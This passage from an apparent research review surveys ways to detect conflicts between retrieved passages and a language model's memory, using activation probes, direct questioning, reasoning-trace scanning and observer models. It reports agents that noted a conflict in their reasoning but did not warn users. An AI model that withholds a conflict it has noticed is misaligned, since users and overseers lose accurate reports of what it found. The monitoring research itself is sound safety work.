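The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, which overstates it. An AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The 45% also came from a keyword search that missed some urgent recommendations, and a better search raised it to 73%.

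The probe may also have had an easy cue. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real patient messages. Hazards appeared in 66% of the doctors' cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored above 0.95 at every layer, which would fit a cue in the wording.

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of editing the model's internals so that it would act on the signal. The best one corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another, which used a sparse autoencoder, changed no answers. The researchers suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

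The same arrangement makes sense for knowledge conflicts. So far, steering has made models disclose the conflict in only some of the answers that would otherwise have omitted it, and models that acknowledge a contradiction may still give dangerous advice. If a program outside the model issues the warning, neither problem can stop it from appearing.

### Existing systems and their users

Most published systems that abstain do so when documents conflict with each other, which they can detect without access to the model's stored knowledge. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) combines evidence from several sources and declines to answer when they conflict too much. Its refusals were appropriate 72.5% of the time, and it refused in 68.3% of the cases where it should have. The figures for an ordinary retrieval system were 15.2% and 8.4%. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) prompts the model to classify the conflict,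 for example as outdated information or misinformation, before it answers or refuses. The prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a false document on its own would cause no conflict.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open-weight models on biomedical questions and found that a score combining confidence with disagreement between documents identified safe answers better than confidence alone. The advantage appeared in the hardest conditions.

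Pham Van and Tran's system warns the user about conflicts with memory. Its full answer gives the information from the passage, the information from the model's memory, and whether the two conflict. When the passage was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B flagged a conflict in 76.9% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 45.6%. For Qwen, the share of questions with a wrong answer and no warning fell from 69.2% under a plain prompt to 11.1% under the system. Part of this drop came from better answers. The plain prompt also left no room for a warning, because it asked only for a short answer.

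Qwen flagged a conflict in 12.7% of cases where the passage was correct. Pham Van and Tran count these as false alarms, but some were probably real conflicts in which the model's memory was wrong, since Qwen's answers without a passage were wrong slightly more often than right. Warning the user about these real conflicts would accurately report the disagreement but make the user doubt a correct passage.

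There seems to be no user study of whether people read warnings from a conflict probe or act on them. The nearest evidence comes from *eTracer* (2026), a tool that highlights the source sentences behind each claim in an answer. Thirty participants decided whether to include each claim as it stood. When the tool marked contradicting sentences in red as well as supporting ones in green, accuracy on contradicted claims more than doubled, to 51.9%.

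That is a large improvement, but participants still got nearly half of the contradicted claims wrong. The highlights came from human annotations rather than the tool's predictions, so all of them were supposed to be correct. A real detector with many false alarms would probably help less, especially once users learned to ignore it.

The content of the warning may also matter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a PDF, with or without extra help. Retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy, but people relied on the AI more with the explanations and less with the passages. This favours a warning that shows the disputed sentence next to the model's remembered answer over one in which the model explains which to believe. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*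 (2025) reports that earlier studies found benefits from some ways of showing uncertainty but not from others.

### Asking the model or reading another one

A probe requires access to activations, which users of commercial models don't have. They can instead ask the model whether a passage conflicts with its stored knowledge. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. The model generated a short description of each of about 9,000 entities from memory, and the researchers swapped names to create a conflicting version. They then gave the model one of the two versions and asked for a yes or no answer.

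GPT-3.5 almost never raised a false alarm when asked directly, but it missed 86% of the conflicts. Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal. The researchers' four-step prompt, which has the model recall what it knows and check the passage sentence by sentence, had the best F1 score without extra training. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of conflicting and agreeing passages.

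| Method | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings if 5% of passages conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 14.4% | 0.251 | 0.01% | 98% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 0.779 | 0.1% | 96% |
| Four-step prompt | 72.8% | 0.802 | 8.7% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned model | 93.0% | 0.953 | 2.2% | 69% |

The four-step prompt has a slightly higher F1 score than step-by-step reasoning, but it would do much worse where conflicts are rare because it raises far more false alarms. Even the fine-tuned model would miss the 80% target.

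These false-alarm rates would probably be higher on real documents. The agreeing passages were GPT-3.5's own descriptions, so they contained little that was new to it. A real article about the same entity would include unfamiliar details, and the model might wrongly flag some of them as contradictions. Many of the conflicts were also easy to detect, since about two thirds of them replaced the main entity throughout the text.

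GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones should do better, but they still need to be asked about conflicts. In the study by Lee and colleagues, models acknowledged conflicting instructions far more often when asked directly than during a task. Asking requires at least one more call to the model, and more elaborate procedures require several. Pham Van and Tran's procedure takes 5 to 6 seconds per question.

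Wang and colleagues argue that models should give users both the passage's answer and their own stored answer, and let users choose. GPT-3.5 got both right in 3% of cases with a plain instruction and 57% with the researchers' best prompt. GPT-4 reached 66%. A model might therefore correctly warn of a conflict but misstate one of the answers.

Some models already write about the conflict in their reasoning, so a program could look for it there. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examined agents that had adopted corrupted results from a search tool or a code executor. Only 4.2% of their final answers warned the user. In the code tasks, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of the reasoning behind such answers and mentioned the correct value in 64 to 73%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of its available reasoning summaries for search tasks but never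 warned the user.

For these models, a program that reads the reasoning could issue most of the missing warnings without a probe. It would be less reliable for Claude, which mentions conflicts more often in its justifications than in its reasoning, according to Luo and colleagues. Providers may also show only a summary of the reasoning, or hide it entirely.

When the generating model is closed, a separate open model can also be used to check its text. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) call this second model an observer in *A Single Direction of Truth*. The observer reads the source followed by the generated text, and a linear probe at the final full stop predicts whether the source supports the last sentence. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe's F1 score was 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries. On ContraTales, a set of short stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald character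 going for a haircut, the score was about 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with Gemma-2-27B.

Unlike a conflict probe, this observer checks whether the generated text fits the source. If a false passage says Taiwan and the model answers Taiwan, the observer should not flag the answer. It would flag the answer if the model ignored the passage and answered from memory instead.

One could also train a conflict probe on the observer and apply it while the observer reads the passage. The score would then measure conflict with the observer's stored knowledge. A small observer would miss conflicts over facts it never learned, and an old one would flag changes that the answering model has already learned. If the aim is to catch bad passages, however, the observer's knowledge doesn't need to match the answering model's. An observer with more stored knowledge might do better than a probe on the answering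 model, but testing this would require comparing the two on the same passages.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answering model | Activations | Almost none for a whole prompt | 80–90% accuracy on swapped passages |
| Asking the model | Text only | One or more calls | F1 of 0.25–0.80 for GPT-3.5, 0.95 after fine-tuning |
| Searching the reasoning | Reasoning text | Very little | Conflict mentioned in 63–96% of adopting runs in three models |
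| Observer probe | An open model | One pass through the observer | F1 of 0.75–0.99 for unsupported text |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. For an open model, the sensible design that needs the least compute is probably to run a probe on every prompt and then question the model directly about the prompts the probe flags. For a closed model, the best-tested option is to question the model directly and give it room to reason.

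### When the passage and memory agree

None of these methods warns the user when the passage and the model's memory contain the same mistake. A popular misconception may appear in both, and so may an outdated fact if the retrieved page is as old as the training data. The absence of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right.

Agreement also hides where the answer came from. A model may appear to summarise a document while reciting something it memorised, and the text would look the same either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, address this with a method that they call Computational Reality Monitoring. They run the model with and without the passage and measure how far the passage moves its last-token vector along a chosen direction v in each layer:

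shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

A logistic regression then uses the shifts from several layers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data. The tests used 250 Wikipedia passages and nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the text reached at most 0.60. Features based on the models' outputs added almost nothing.

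The labels are questionable, however. The passages labelled as training data date from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. All nine models appeared years later and probably also trained on many of the newer passages. The classifier may partly detect a passage's age. The researchers matched passages by topic in one control, but that wouldn't remove the age cue. On another collection, MIMIR, the signal collapsed.

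A model may have seen a passage in training without recalling it for a particular answer, and Yu and colleagues say that their method can't certify the source of any single response. Brink and colleagues' attribution probe comes closer, but nobody can check its results when the passage and the model's stored knowledge give the same answer. A better test would edit the passage slightly and see whether the answer changes with it.
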